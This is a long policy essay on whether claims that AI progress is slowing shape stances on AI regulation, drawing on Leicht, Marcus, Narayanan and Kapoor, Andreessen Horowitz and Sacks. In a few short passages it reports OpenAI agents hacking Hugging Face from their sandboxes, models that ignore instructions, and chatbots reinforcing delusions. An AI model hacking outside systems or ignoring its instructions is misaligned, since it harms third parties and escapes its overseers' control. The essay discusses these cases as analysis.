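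Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control dangerous AI systems. Greenblatt says it makes little difference whether someone's median forecast for AGI is 6 or 15 years away. He thinks it matters much more if the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rises from 20 percent to 50 percent. People who expect AGI in 2030 and people who expect it in 2039 can therefore agree on most policies.

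Greenblatt had thought that models might be able to do eight-hour software tasks by the time GPT-5 came out, but GPT-5 managed tasks of a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he calls AGI before 2029 substantially less likely than he had before, even though progress that year had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate. Forecasters who are disappointed because they expected a larger acceleration can sound as if they are reporting a slowdown.

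### Leicht on the dangers of a plateau

The Center for AI Policy treated slower progress as a chance to prepare. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that governments would probably waste that chance. Anton Leicht, then a policy specialist at the AI think tank KIRA, wrote the piece three months before the press reports.

He thought a plateau could have economic or technical causes. Investors might cut funding if AI did not become profitable, or language models might prove unsuitable for tasks that require more independent action, forcing developers to switch to another approach. In either case he expected the plateau to be temporary, because cheaper computing and better algorithms would eventually make AI worth investing in again.

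In the meantime, support for regulation would fall. Politicians would see few new harms and relax, while companies pressed them to remove rules to speed up progress. Earlier warnings would also look foolish. If campaigners have said that the next model will help terrorists make biological weapons, and it turns out to be useless for this, legislators may stop trusting them even when they propose something different. Leicht called this a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect.

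The next kind of AI might also have different dangers. Deep learning, the method behind today's models, made AI systems much harder to inspect than simple decision-making software, but it also eased an older fear that machines would pursue a single goal too literally. Safety techniques developed for language models may not work on whatever replaces them, and regulators would have to find out whether they do while the new systems were improving quickly.

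Leicht wanted campaigners to stop overstating what current models would soon do and to say openly that progress might plateau. He wanted governments to hire experts and give them the tools and access to follow what AI developers were doing, which he expected to work better than "any static framework we could build today". His analysis therefore supports building up regulators more than it supports any particular rule, although regulators may need new laws to get access to companies' models.

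### How resources build up during a plateau

Leicht's most original point was that a plateau can make later progress faster. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Progress stops because developers lack a good idea, but chips keep getting cheaper and companies keep building power stations and training engineers.
2. Developers have no reason to train much larger models, so they don't use these extra resources for that purpose.
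3. Someone finds a method that works.
4. Developers apply all the accumulated resources to it at once, and capability jumps.

Operations per dollar double about every two years, so after a six-year plateau the same budget buys eight times as much computing. At the recent rate of fourfold a year, developers would take a year and a half to scale up eightfold, but after the plateau they could do it in their first large training run. Leicht gave the example of language models appearing when computing was 100 times cheaper. Cheaper chips alone would take about 13 years to produce that gain, so the effect is large only after a long plateau or if companies have also built up a large stock of chips for other purposes.

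In this mechanism, the plateau reduces warning time near the end, but dangerous AI doesn't arrive earlier than it would have without a plateau. Had training compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would have risen about 4,000-fold in those six years, not eightfold. Governments first get six extra years and are worse off only if they do nothing with them, so Leicht's argument depends heavily on the complacency.

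The first step is also less certain if the plateau begins because investors lose interest. Leicht thought chips would keep improving because many industries use them. But Nvidia now earns most of its revenue from AI data centres, so an investment slump would leave chip designers with less money for research.

Leicht described a similar build-up in adoption. During a plateau, people keep connecting existing models to their email, customer records and office software. When a better model arrives, companies can install it in all of them almost immediately. When the first chatbots made their worst mistakes, people were trying them out as a novelty and hardly anyone depended on them. After a plateau, a flaw in a new model could affect hospitals and banks on the day of its release.

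### How well the evidence fits Leicht's account

No plateau occurred in 2025 or 2026, so events have not confirmed the whole mechanism. Even GPT-5 launched during rapid progress. According to METR figures that Obsolete cites, the 50% time horizon rose from nine seconds for GPT-3 to five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The second increase was smaller, about 27-fold instead of 33-fold, but it took 29 months instead of 34, so the doubling time fell slightly, from 6.7 months to 6.1.

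Reasoning models are the best support for Leicht's account of resources. Developers already had strong pre-trained models and plenty of chips when they learned to improve reasoning with reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI found a sudden jump followed by a steeper trend. That looks like a small version of what he predicted, without the preceding pause. The later acceleration at Anthropic fits his account less well, because METR did not attribute it to faster growth in training compute.

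There is more evidence of complacency. Sacks's post about GPT-5 was almost exactly the reaction Leicht feared, and it came after only one disappointing launch. Mowshowitz compared such statements to dismissing, in 1911, a 1906 warning about a growing risk of war between the great powers. But the launch doesn't seem to have changed American policy much, and by September 2026 the risks of AI were again a major political issue. A plateau of several years might do more lasting damage to the case for regulation.

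Some people who worried about complacency wanted to counter it with vivid stories about AI risk, which could make it worse. *The biggest fallout from GPT-5’s botched launch*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, recommended more stories like *AI 2027* to stop policymakers from reading too much into weak releases. Such stories do get attention, and the post notes that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. But a story that gives dates is easy to mock once they pass, as Leicht had warned a year earlier.

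The adoption part of his argument has mixed support. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025), the consultant Said Kaymakci writes that when OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5, people who had built their work around the old models found that their systems no longer worked properly. ChatGPT had about 700 million users at the time, and OpenAI brought the old models back after protests. Two years earlier, few people would have depended on such models enough to complain.

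Many people use AI in fairly shallow ways. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, less than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. In 2024, 12 percent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. But GPT-5 automatically selected when to reason, which greatly increased the use of reasoning models. A company can therefore spread a new capability very quickly through a product that people already use, but a profession takes much longer to rely on that capability.

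Leicht's later essays deal less with plateaus. In March 2025 he wrote that very large effects of AI "might soon reshape AI policy" and that nobody was prepared. By May 2026 he was predicting that access to frontier AI would soon become "scarce and selective", a concern that would make little sense if progress had stalled. His policy preferences changed less. In July 2025 he argued that the United States might not be ready to regulate AI comprehensively, and in March 2026 he called a pause "bad policy and worse politics". Both positions are compatible with his 2024 advice to build expertise before committing to a fixed set of rules.

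### Marcus on language models and the law

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has doubted language models and called for regulation throughout this period. He testified alongside Altman to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and asked for a federal AI agency. According to *Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*, he said that no machine could yet really improve itself. A month later, in *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) told senators that companies should pay for audits of their own generative AI systems and that the government needed a way to enforce the rules. When senators asked about teenagers, he replied that chatbots could influence what people believe and that he saw no immediate way to guarantee their safety.

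Gary Marcus made an economic argument in his 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes his complaint that AI companies want the public to bear the costs of their products, such as misinformation and kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices, "without them paying a nickel". Economists call such costs externalities, and they are a standard reason for regulation.

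In 2025 Marcus tied the case for regulation more closely to a slowdown. He wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that companies had invested about half a trillion dollars in the idea that scaling would lead to AGI, and that scaling had failed to do so. That September he wrote in *How to Rethink A.I*, published in The New York Times, that GPT-5 showed "decisively that scaling has lost steam". He thought AGI by 2027 was now unlikely and wanted laws against harms such as misinformation, deepfakes and cybercrime.

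Marcus's evidence on scaling was weaker than he suggested. GPT-5 did not use a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, so it could not show decisively what such an increase would do. xAI's Grok 4 was a better example, since he said it had taken 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and was only moderately better. But under a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute removes only about 21 percent of the avoidable error, and it is hard to say whether "moderately better" is a larger or smaller improvement than that.

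His case for regulation also did not depend on the claim that progress is slowing. He had asked for audits, enforcement and an agency in 2023, before Grok 4 or GPT-5 existed. The harms he listed in 2025 would be no more acceptable if AI were improving quickly, and deepfakes and cybercrime would probably get worse.

By 2026 he was relying on a different argument. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) wrote on 9 September that the problem with today's machines is that they are too unreliable to trust, not that they are "too smart", and that companies are giving them more and more power. He thinks extinction is unlikely but worries about catastrophes, including AI-designed pathogens, wars started by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure. He called for a pause on AI that developers can't control, until they can make it reliable. He also called for a public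 boycott because he had lost faith in the government.

This argument is more convincing than the one about scaling, because a system can be both powerful and unreliable. A model that finds security holes very well but sometimes ignores its instructions is more dangerous than a model with only one of these traits. The argument also holds if progress is rapid, as long as reliability improves more slowly than capability.

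His technical remedy is less convincing. He wants developers to consider returning to deterministic AI, which always gives the same output for the same input, and he points out that no search engine has ever hacked a website by itself. But a deterministic program can make the same mistake every time, and search engines don't hack websites mainly because nobody has given them the ability to.

Marcus does not support every proposal to restrict AI. He opposed the permanent ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) because he thought it was too broad, would leave the United States behind and neglected current risks. He preferred a rule that would let developers build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. Two weeks later, in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he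 answered opponents of regulation who say that lawsuits are enough. He agreed that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but said that this was no argument against regulation. In October he told Fox Business that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety framework was sufficient (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

### Whether present harms depend on the pace

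Other critics go further than Marcus and say that talk of AGI itself protects companies from regulation. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that expecting AGI soon gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect their citizens. It adds that people who warn of existential risk help the companies they criticise by making AI look more powerful than it is. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the field's name is a marketing term that has covered unrelated technologies since 1956. She says the shared name makes a program that predicts how proteins fold and a program that writes text sound like a single advancing technology.

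AI Now cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that the companies' confidence was unusual in early 2025, but it concerns only scaling and doesn't show whether a hiring program discriminates.

Governments can justify rules against present harms without forecasting AI progress. If software unfairly rejects job applicants today, a government has the same reason to stop it whether the next model is much better or no better. But the pace of progress can affect which remedy works. Better models will probably invent fewer facts, so legislators might reasonably expect that problem to shrink. They will also produce more convincing fakes of people's voices, so fast progress may require firmer laws against fraud.

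A slowdown claim matters if legislators have time for only one kind of rule, because spending a whole session on catastrophic risks would be a mistake if those risks are decades away. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" the debate that September, and that this language misdirects public concern and derails lawmaking. Lofgren had likewise objected that SB 1047 neglected existing harms.

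There is little evidence of such a trade-off, however. In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes the same month he vetoed SB 1047, and in 2025 he signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after SB 53. In April 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It has passed no comparable law on catastrophic risk. AI Now has a stronger point about the federal government's enthusiasm for AI companies, but belief in AGI is only one possible reason for that enthusiasm. Others are money, jobs and competition with China.

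Misleading claims are a partial exception, because a company's statements about progress can themselves cause harm. Kaymakci thought that GPT-5 had revealed a plateau and that Altman's earlier promises about AGI might come close to securities fraud. He wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to get involved. But a plateau would not prove fraud, because under American law investors generally have to show that an executive knew a statement was misleading or was reckless about it. An internal email admitting that AGI was far away would be stronger evidence than a disappointing product.

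Claims about existing products are much easier to check than forecasts of AI progress. In 2024 the FTC acted against DoNotPay for advertising "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. The FTC did not have to predict how AI would develop.

Kaymakci's case for regulation, like the Center for AI Policy's, did not depend on whether progress was slowing. He also considered the possibility that sceptics were wrong and OpenAI was close to AGI, which he found more alarming because a company that mishandled a product launch might mishandle AGI too. He wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and a federal board that could recall dangerous systems.

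### Slow capability and slow effects

People often mistake the prediction that AI will change society slowly for a prediction that AI itself will improve slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have spent much of the past two years explaining the difference. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies. By "normal" they mean that people will adapt to AI and control it as they have other technologies, not that its effects will be small.

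They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into a useful product, people learn to use it, and organisations and laws change to make full use of it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better technology has existed for decades and the drawbacks of keeping the old systems are well known.

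The fastest social change from AI so far could coincide with a plateau in capability, because AI's effects also depend on how many firms use it. Suppose AI can do a fifth of the work in an industry, and a tenth of the firms use it fully. AI then does 2 percent of the industry's work. If models stop improving but the share of firms using them rises to a half, AI does 10 percent of the work. If models improve until they can do two-fifths of the work but no more firms adopt them, AI does only 4 percent.

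Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled when interest in their essay rose after the launch of GPT-5. They wrote that they expect slow effects because adaptation takes time even when capabilities advance rapidly, "not because capabilities will hit a wall". In their view, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether anyone agrees with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that policy focus more on how people deploy AI and less on how fast developers improve it. They emphasise resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harm, because social effects are harder to predict than technical developments. Few people expected chatbots to reinforce some users' delusions, and the widely predicted wave of AI manipulation in elections did not happen. They give the example of Kokotajlo, whose 2021 predictions about the technology of 2026 were "eerily accurate" but whose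 predictions about its social effects mostly were not.

Their view gives little support for removing existing rules. They expect doctors to adopt AI carefully partly because malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage recklessness. A government that repealed those rules because it expected AI's effects to be slow anyway would remove one of the causes of that slowness.

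The weakest part of their argument is the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face were working in OpenAI's own sandboxes, and nobody outside the company had to adopt them first. A developer can also use a model internally to speed up its research, as Anthropic has done, without waiting for hospitals or schools to adopt it. Slow adoption limits AI's economic effects much more than it limits accidents like the Hugging Face hack.

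In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani, an AI policy researcher, and announced a new research nonprofit, STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They criticise people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They write that slowing change can "buy valuable time", but that protecting the status quo for its own sake blocks improvements such as safer self-driving cars.

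The restatement takes self-improving AI more seriously than its authors did in 2025, when they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it and that it was not central to their disagreement with *AI 2027*. They now plan to measure progress towards it, because doing so could provide early warning of AI's effects. They still think AI is much worse at open-ended research than at tasks a computer can check, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents wrote in one of their experiments.

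They and Leicht make different forecasts about who will have access to the best models, though neither forecast requires AI progress to slow. The three expect very capable AI to remain widely available, so they want society to prepare for misuse instead of relying on keeping models from people who would misuse them. If Leicht is right that access will become scarce, governments will have fewer users to worry about and more reason to supervise the few companies that control the models.

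## Whether speakers change their account of the pace to suit the policy

The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to pass legislation regardless of whether AI progress was fast or slow, and some opponents of regulation have been just as consistent in opposing it at either pace. People on both sides may sincerely believe what they say about the pace, or they may pick whichever account helps their policy at the time. Private messages could show which, but they rarely become public, so outsiders have to compare what people said and did on different occasions.

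### Three tests

The audience test compares what a speaker tells different audiences about the pace at about the same time. If an executive tells investors on Monday that progress is accelerating and tells legislators on Tuesday that it has stalled, new research is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the two statements have to be about the same thing. Saying that models are improving quickly doesn't contradict saying that hospitals are slow to adopt them. Consistency doesn't prove sincerity, because a speaker may gain from telling everyone the same exaggeration.

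The reversal test checks whether a speaker's policy stays the same when their claim about the pace of AI progress reverses. If it does, the claim was probably not the reason for the policy. The speaker may have other good reasons for it, just as a person can want seat belts in fast and slow cars.

One test is whether the speaker has given anything up because of the claim. An investor who sells AI shares because they expect a plateau has backed that view with money. Most people who comment on AI have no such opportunity, so the fact that they haven't sacrificed anything is only weak evidence against them. People also make sacrifices for unrelated reasons.

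Even a clear contradiction should usually change an observer's opinion of a speaker only moderately. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a speaker picks claims for their effect, and that such speakers contradict themselves 60 percent of the time, while sincere speakers do so 20 percent of the time because of loose wording or a change in the evidence. One contradiction then raises the observer's estimate to 43 percent.

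### Andreessen and Horowitz on the ceiling

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, made the best-known slowdown claim by major AI investors in a podcast released on 5 November 2024. Andreessen said that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had been far ahead two years earlier but that six models were now on par. "They're sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities," he said, according to Observer. Horowitz agreed that "we've really slowed down in terms of the amount of improvement".

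Benzinga's *AI Capabilities Plateauing, Say Andreessen Horowitz Founders* reports that they also gave technical reasons. Andreessen said that developers had trained their largest models on the internet, which holds a limited amount of text, and were now hiring thousands of programmers, doctors and lawyers to write answers by hand. Horowitz expected shortages of chips, then power, then cooling.

Their evidence for a slowdown was weak. Six similar models show close competition, which can occur at any pace. Horowitz compared the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with earlier steps. But GPT-3.5 reached the public with ChatGPT less than four months before GPT-4 came out, while GPT-3 came more than a year after GPT-2. A smaller improvement in a shorter time does not necessarily mean slower progress.

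The remarks came five weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) describe the episode that the firm posted that day, *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, as covering the policies that AI startups need to thrive. Four days earlier, they had published a joint statement with Microsoft's leaders, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which called AI "the most consequential innovation we have seen in a generation" and compared it to the printing press, electricity and the internet.

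This pair comes closest to failing the audience test but does not fail it. A technology can be enormously important and still be improving slowly, as electricity is today. The firm made both statements publicly and both times asked for policies that would help startups, so it was not adjusting its account for people with different powers over it.

There is also some reason to think the founders believed what they said, since some well-informed people shared their view. Sutskever told Reuters the following week that gains from larger pre-training had plateaued. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* calls him perhaps the most influential supporter of the idea that scaling improves models, which made his admission significant. It also notes that Marcus had argued in April 2024 that language models were reaching diminishing returns.

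They had financial reasons both for and against announcing a ceiling on AI progress. Andreessen Horowitz had set aside $2.25 billion for AI applications and infrastructure that year, and a firm with so much money in AI would not normally want to announce a ceiling. But a ceiling for the leading models would help challengers such as Mistral, in which the firm had led an investment. It would also help startups that build products on other companies' models, because the next model would be less likely to make their products obsolete.

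### From a ceiling to continued scaling

Andreessen had a very different view by April 2026. In Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser*, he said he was "a complete believer" that the scaling laws would continue. He expected walls to appear and engineers to "punch through" them, and thought it would be "essentially suicidal" to bet that AI would disappoint in the next few years.

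New evidence can explain much of this change. Andreessen said that well-informed sceptics still had a case until the spring of 2025, and that reasoning models, first OpenAI's o1 and then DeepSeek's R1, were the answer to it. Better coding tools, agents and the first signs of AI improving itself followed. METR's measurements support him. They show that the leading models improved very quickly during 2025 and early 2026, which gave people good reason to change their opinions.

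The explanation does not fit perfectly. OpenAI had released o1 in preview about eight weeks before the podcast, so some of the evidence was already available. Andreessen had also said that capabilities were reaching a ceiling, which is slightly different from the doubt he attributed to sceptics, about whether language models would ever be reliable enough for coding, medicine or law. But few people understood in November 2024 how far reasoning models would go, and he was not unusual in underestimating them.

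Andreessen still expects AI to change society slowly. According to his firm's summary, a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), both utopians and doomers are too optimistic about the pace of change, because eight billion people and their institutions are messy. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish AI's capabilities from its effects. A listener who heard only this part of the interview could easily mistake it for a claim that AI progress is slowing.

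The firm's policy stayed much the same while its founder's forecast changed. In December 2024 Casado wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they had evidence of new kinds of risk. In mid-2025, when Andreessen already thought the sceptics had lost the argument, Perault defended the same approach in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. He wanted governments to punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. He said rules on frontier models would create a concentrated market in which a founder with five or ten engineers could not compete.

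That argument doesn't depend on the pace of progress. Labenz, who was interviewing Perault, suggested rules that would last only three to five years, so that they would expire if predictions of rapid progress proved to be hype. If the forecast had been Perault's main concern, this should have largely satisfied him. He liked such experiments in general, but compared strict temporary rules to making a runner carry a 20-pound backpack for the first mile. So his main objection was the burden on startups.

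Andreessen's newer forecast somewhat weakens this objection. He told Latent Space that chips and other parts would be in short supply for years. If he is right, very few startups will be able to train a frontier model, regardless of the law. Perault answers that natural barriers are no reason to add legal ones. That is reasonable, but it matters less if hardly anyone could get past the natural barriers.

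### What the firm's investments show

The firm kept raising money for AI after its founders spoke of a ceiling. Five months after those remarks, Reuters' *Exclusive-Andreessen Horowitz seeks to raise $20 billion megafund* (2025) reported that the firm wanted about $20 billion for growth-stage AI companies, which would have been its largest fund. In October 2025 the founders closed the firm's conference with a talk on model capabilities and why AI was not a bubble, according to a16z's *Beyond Chatbots*.

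On 9 January 2026, *Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) announced more than $15 billion in new funds, including $6.75 billion for growth-stage companies and $1.7 billion each for applications and infrastructure. Not all of the money was for AI, but a16z's stated mission was to help the United States win the next century of technology, starting with AI and crypto. The firm's *We raised $15B. Why?* says that if America fails to win technologically, it "will lose economically, militarily, geopolitically, and culturally".

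These investments don't show that the founders disbelieved what they said in 2024. If capabilities had stopped rising, companies could still have made a great deal of money from existing models, and China could still have competed for the same customers. A venture capital firm also invests mostly other people's money and spreads it widely. a16z's *Marc Andreessen's 2026 Outlook* (2026) says that venture portfolios are meant to back several conflicting outcomes, and Andreessen told a16z listeners that the firm was investing behind every strategy with a plausible chance of working. Such investments reveal very little about which outcome the firm expects. Selling its stakes in AI companies after announcing a ceiling on capabilities would have been much better evidence of belief, but the firm could have been sincere without selling them.

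Andreessen's views now matter more to federal policy because he is on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. When CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed Andreessen on its podcast *Beyond P(doom)*, the introduction treated AI's transformation of the world as settled.

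### Sacks in August and January

In his August 2025 post, Sacks denied that a takeoff was happening. On 21 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he warned that 1,200 different state laws could make the United States "lose the AI race". He also called Americans' pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury", according to *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026). He cited research in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful.

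The two statements are compatible, so they don't show that Sacks switched from reassurance to urgency. He had already described a race in August. As Mowshowitz pointed out, he meant a contest for market share, which a country can lose over several years without any takeoff. The statements were also five months apart, and at Davos he was talking about laws and public opinion, not how quickly models were improving.

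There is a smaller tension between them. In August Sacks found it reassuring that companies kept overtaking each other, which suggests that a competitor who falls behind can catch up. He needs some reason why a country could not do the same. He might answer that state laws would slow American companies every year, not just once. If the laws reduced each year's progress by a tenth, then after five years American companies would be half a year behind where they would otherwise have been, which could matter in a close race. But that answer depends on how much the laws slow companies, and the number of laws is a poor measure of that.

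The reversal test hardly applies to Sacks, because his view of the pace did not clearly reverse. He opposed a government approval process in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that AI was speeding up, but he never accepted their account and he questioned METR's independence. It is therefore impossible to tell whether a change in his view would have changed his policy.

Sacks's investment firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he joined the administration, which shows that he was willing to part with them to take the job. But officials often have to give up investments that conflict with their duties, so the move doesn't show what he expected AI to do.

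### What AI companies tell investors and legislators

AI executives would take a legal risk if they gave investors and legislators contradictory accounts of the pace of progress. American law punishes companies that mislead investors, and knowingly making a false statement to Congress is a crime. An executive who wanted to tailor the account to each audience would therefore be more likely to emphasize different facts than to make contradictory claims.

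The Verge (2024) reported that Amodei spoke at a US government AI safety meeting and an industry conference on the same day in November 2024. At the conference he predicted better models "every some number of months". According to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*, he also wanted regulation to focus narrowly on the worst threats, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Nothing suggests that he gave officials a gloomier forecast earlier that day, which might have indicated that he changed his account to suit the audience.

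Two years later, Anthropic was telling investors and policymakers much the same thing. In its amended securities filing in November 2026, it said it had reached its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. That month Amodei proposed a pause before each new model could help build the next. METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed an early-warning threshold in July, so the company may have been slow to acknowledge the acceleration. But new evidence and the difficulty of judging where the threshold lay could also explain the delay.

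OpenAI is a better example of possible concealment, though it may have hidden a slowdown rather than claimed one. Altman posted "there is no wall" shortly after The Information reported that OpenAI's Orion model had disappointed people inside the company. If he knew that scaling up pre-training was yielding smaller gains, his post left out something important. But OpenAI had just previewed o1, so he could honestly have believed that progress would continue even though one method had faltered. He again predicted rapid progress when he testified to the Senate in May 2025.

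No clear example has come to light of a leading AI company telling investors that progress is fast and legislators that it is slow. But a company that wants investors to value it highly and legislators to take it seriously has a reason to tell both that AI is moving fast, so comparing what it tells them can miss exaggeration. Outside measurement is a better check on such claims. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026 provided some, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

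### The charge that slower development serves incumbents

When the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks said that an antitrust exemption would let them form a cartel. Andreessen had accused big AI companies of wanting regulation for a similar purpose in July 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he cited the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. He said that lawyers and lobbyists helped write the law and that the same huge banks continued to dominate. His firm's spokesperson declined to say which AI companies he meant.

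Andreessen borrowed the word "bootleggers" for people who profit from rules that others support on principle. During Prohibition, religious campaigners supported the ban on alcohol because they thought alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling it illegally. The bootleggers' profits were not evidence that the campaigners were insincere or that alcohol was harmless.

Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends heavily on which companies the rules cover. A slowdown could let them spend less on racing each other, and the cost of safety tests would weigh more heavily on smaller rivals. But they could also lose their lead. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and a law makes only the leader wait three months before using each new model to build the next. After two waits, the rival has caught up. If the law makes both companies wait, the gap stays at six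 months.

The employees' letter of July 2026 is hard to explain as simply an attempt to protect incumbents. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They wanted the US government to support the technical and political tools that would make a later slowdown possible, but did not ask anyone to slow down at that point. Many employees of AI companies own shares or options, so a real slowdown could cost them a lot of money. Signing required little sacrifice, however, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

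Critics can fairly ask why companies that say they want slower progress continue to train more powerful models. One answer is that a company gains little safety by slowing down if its competitors carry on. It can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still prefer to race if the others will not stop. The same behaviour would suit a company that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up, so looking at what a company has sacrificed for its stated position cannot distinguish the two motives.

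The charge of self-interest is strongest against particular proposals, such as an antitrust exemption with no independent supervision or a licence that only large companies can afford. Self-interest is a much weaker explanation for why the calls became louder in 2026, because the companies had similar commercial interests in 2023. By 2026 they also had evidence that AI was speeding up their own research.

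### Safety advocates and the same tests

The reversal test gives nearly the same result for the Center for AI Policy as for Andreessen Horowitz, because the Center wanted legislation soon whether progress was slow or fast. The Center led with whichever forecast was in the news, which made its case more topical, though its argument did not depend on this.

The Center was open about this, though, and never hid its doubts about the reports of a slowdown. A speaker can make an "even if progress slows" argument without believing in a slowdown. Andreessen and Horowitz, by contrast, said that progress had slowed. But they had less need to explain how their policy followed from that, because the firm usually defended the policy on other grounds.

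Other people worried about AI have admitted things that weakened their own case for urgency. Greenblatt publicly lowered his estimate of the chance of AGI before 2029 after GPT-5 came out, and Leicht urged campaigners to say openly that progress might plateau. They probably lost some influence with allies as a result, but little else.

There seems to be no clear case of a prominent safety advocate describing the pace one way to donors and another way to legislators. Advocates could still have a motive to do so, since an advocacy group may raise more money when people are frightened, just as an AI company may sell more shares when people are excited. But the sums are usually far smaller for advocacy groups, and the available evidence against safety advocates is more about weak reasoning than changing stories.

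### The comparison with manufactured doubt

Some supporters of regulation compare calls to wait for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's campaign against health warnings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, makes the comparison most carefully. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased science to make the risks look doubtful, then told the public there was not enough evidence to act.

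The paper invites readers to guess who said three similar things about the need for evidence. The quotations come from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper by the physicist Fred Singer against climate action, and Lofgren and other members of Congress on SB 1047. The exercise shows that the same wording can delay useful laws, but not that the people who use it are wrong. Scientists who doubted that mobile phones cause brain cancer also asked for better evidence, and later research has mostly supported them.

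Casper and colleagues warn against jumping to conclusions from quotations or treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. The people they quote include Casado and Newsom, who had very different views of the bill's purpose, and the academics Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not sell AI models.

The evidence about conflicts of interest is more specific. A well-known article calling for evidence-based AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had commercial affiliations that it did not disclose. One was vice president of AI research at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Readers should have had this information. Still, most of these roles were public, and the article was about standards of evidence and did not claim that AI progress was slowing.

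The tobacco case rests on much more than similar wording or undisclosed jobs. Internal documents show that tobacco companies knew smoking was harmful and addictive while they publicly denied it. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette company, wrote that nicotine was addictive, and a 1969 company memo included the line "doubt is our product". After reviewing this kind of evidence, a federal judge ruled in 2006 that the major companies had defrauded the public for decades.

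There is no comparable public evidence about slowdown claims, such as a memo showing that Andreessen, Horowitz, Sacks or Casado privately expected rapid progress while publicly denying it. On another subject, Andreessen Horowitz told the British Parliament and President Biden in 2023 that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that people cannot fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Casado later conceded that this was false. Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, accuses the firm of lying to avoid regulation. A false statement is only a lie if the speaker knows it is false, and one signatory of the letter to Biden, the programmer John Carmack, said he had not proofread it. But the episode is a good reason to check the firm's technical claims.

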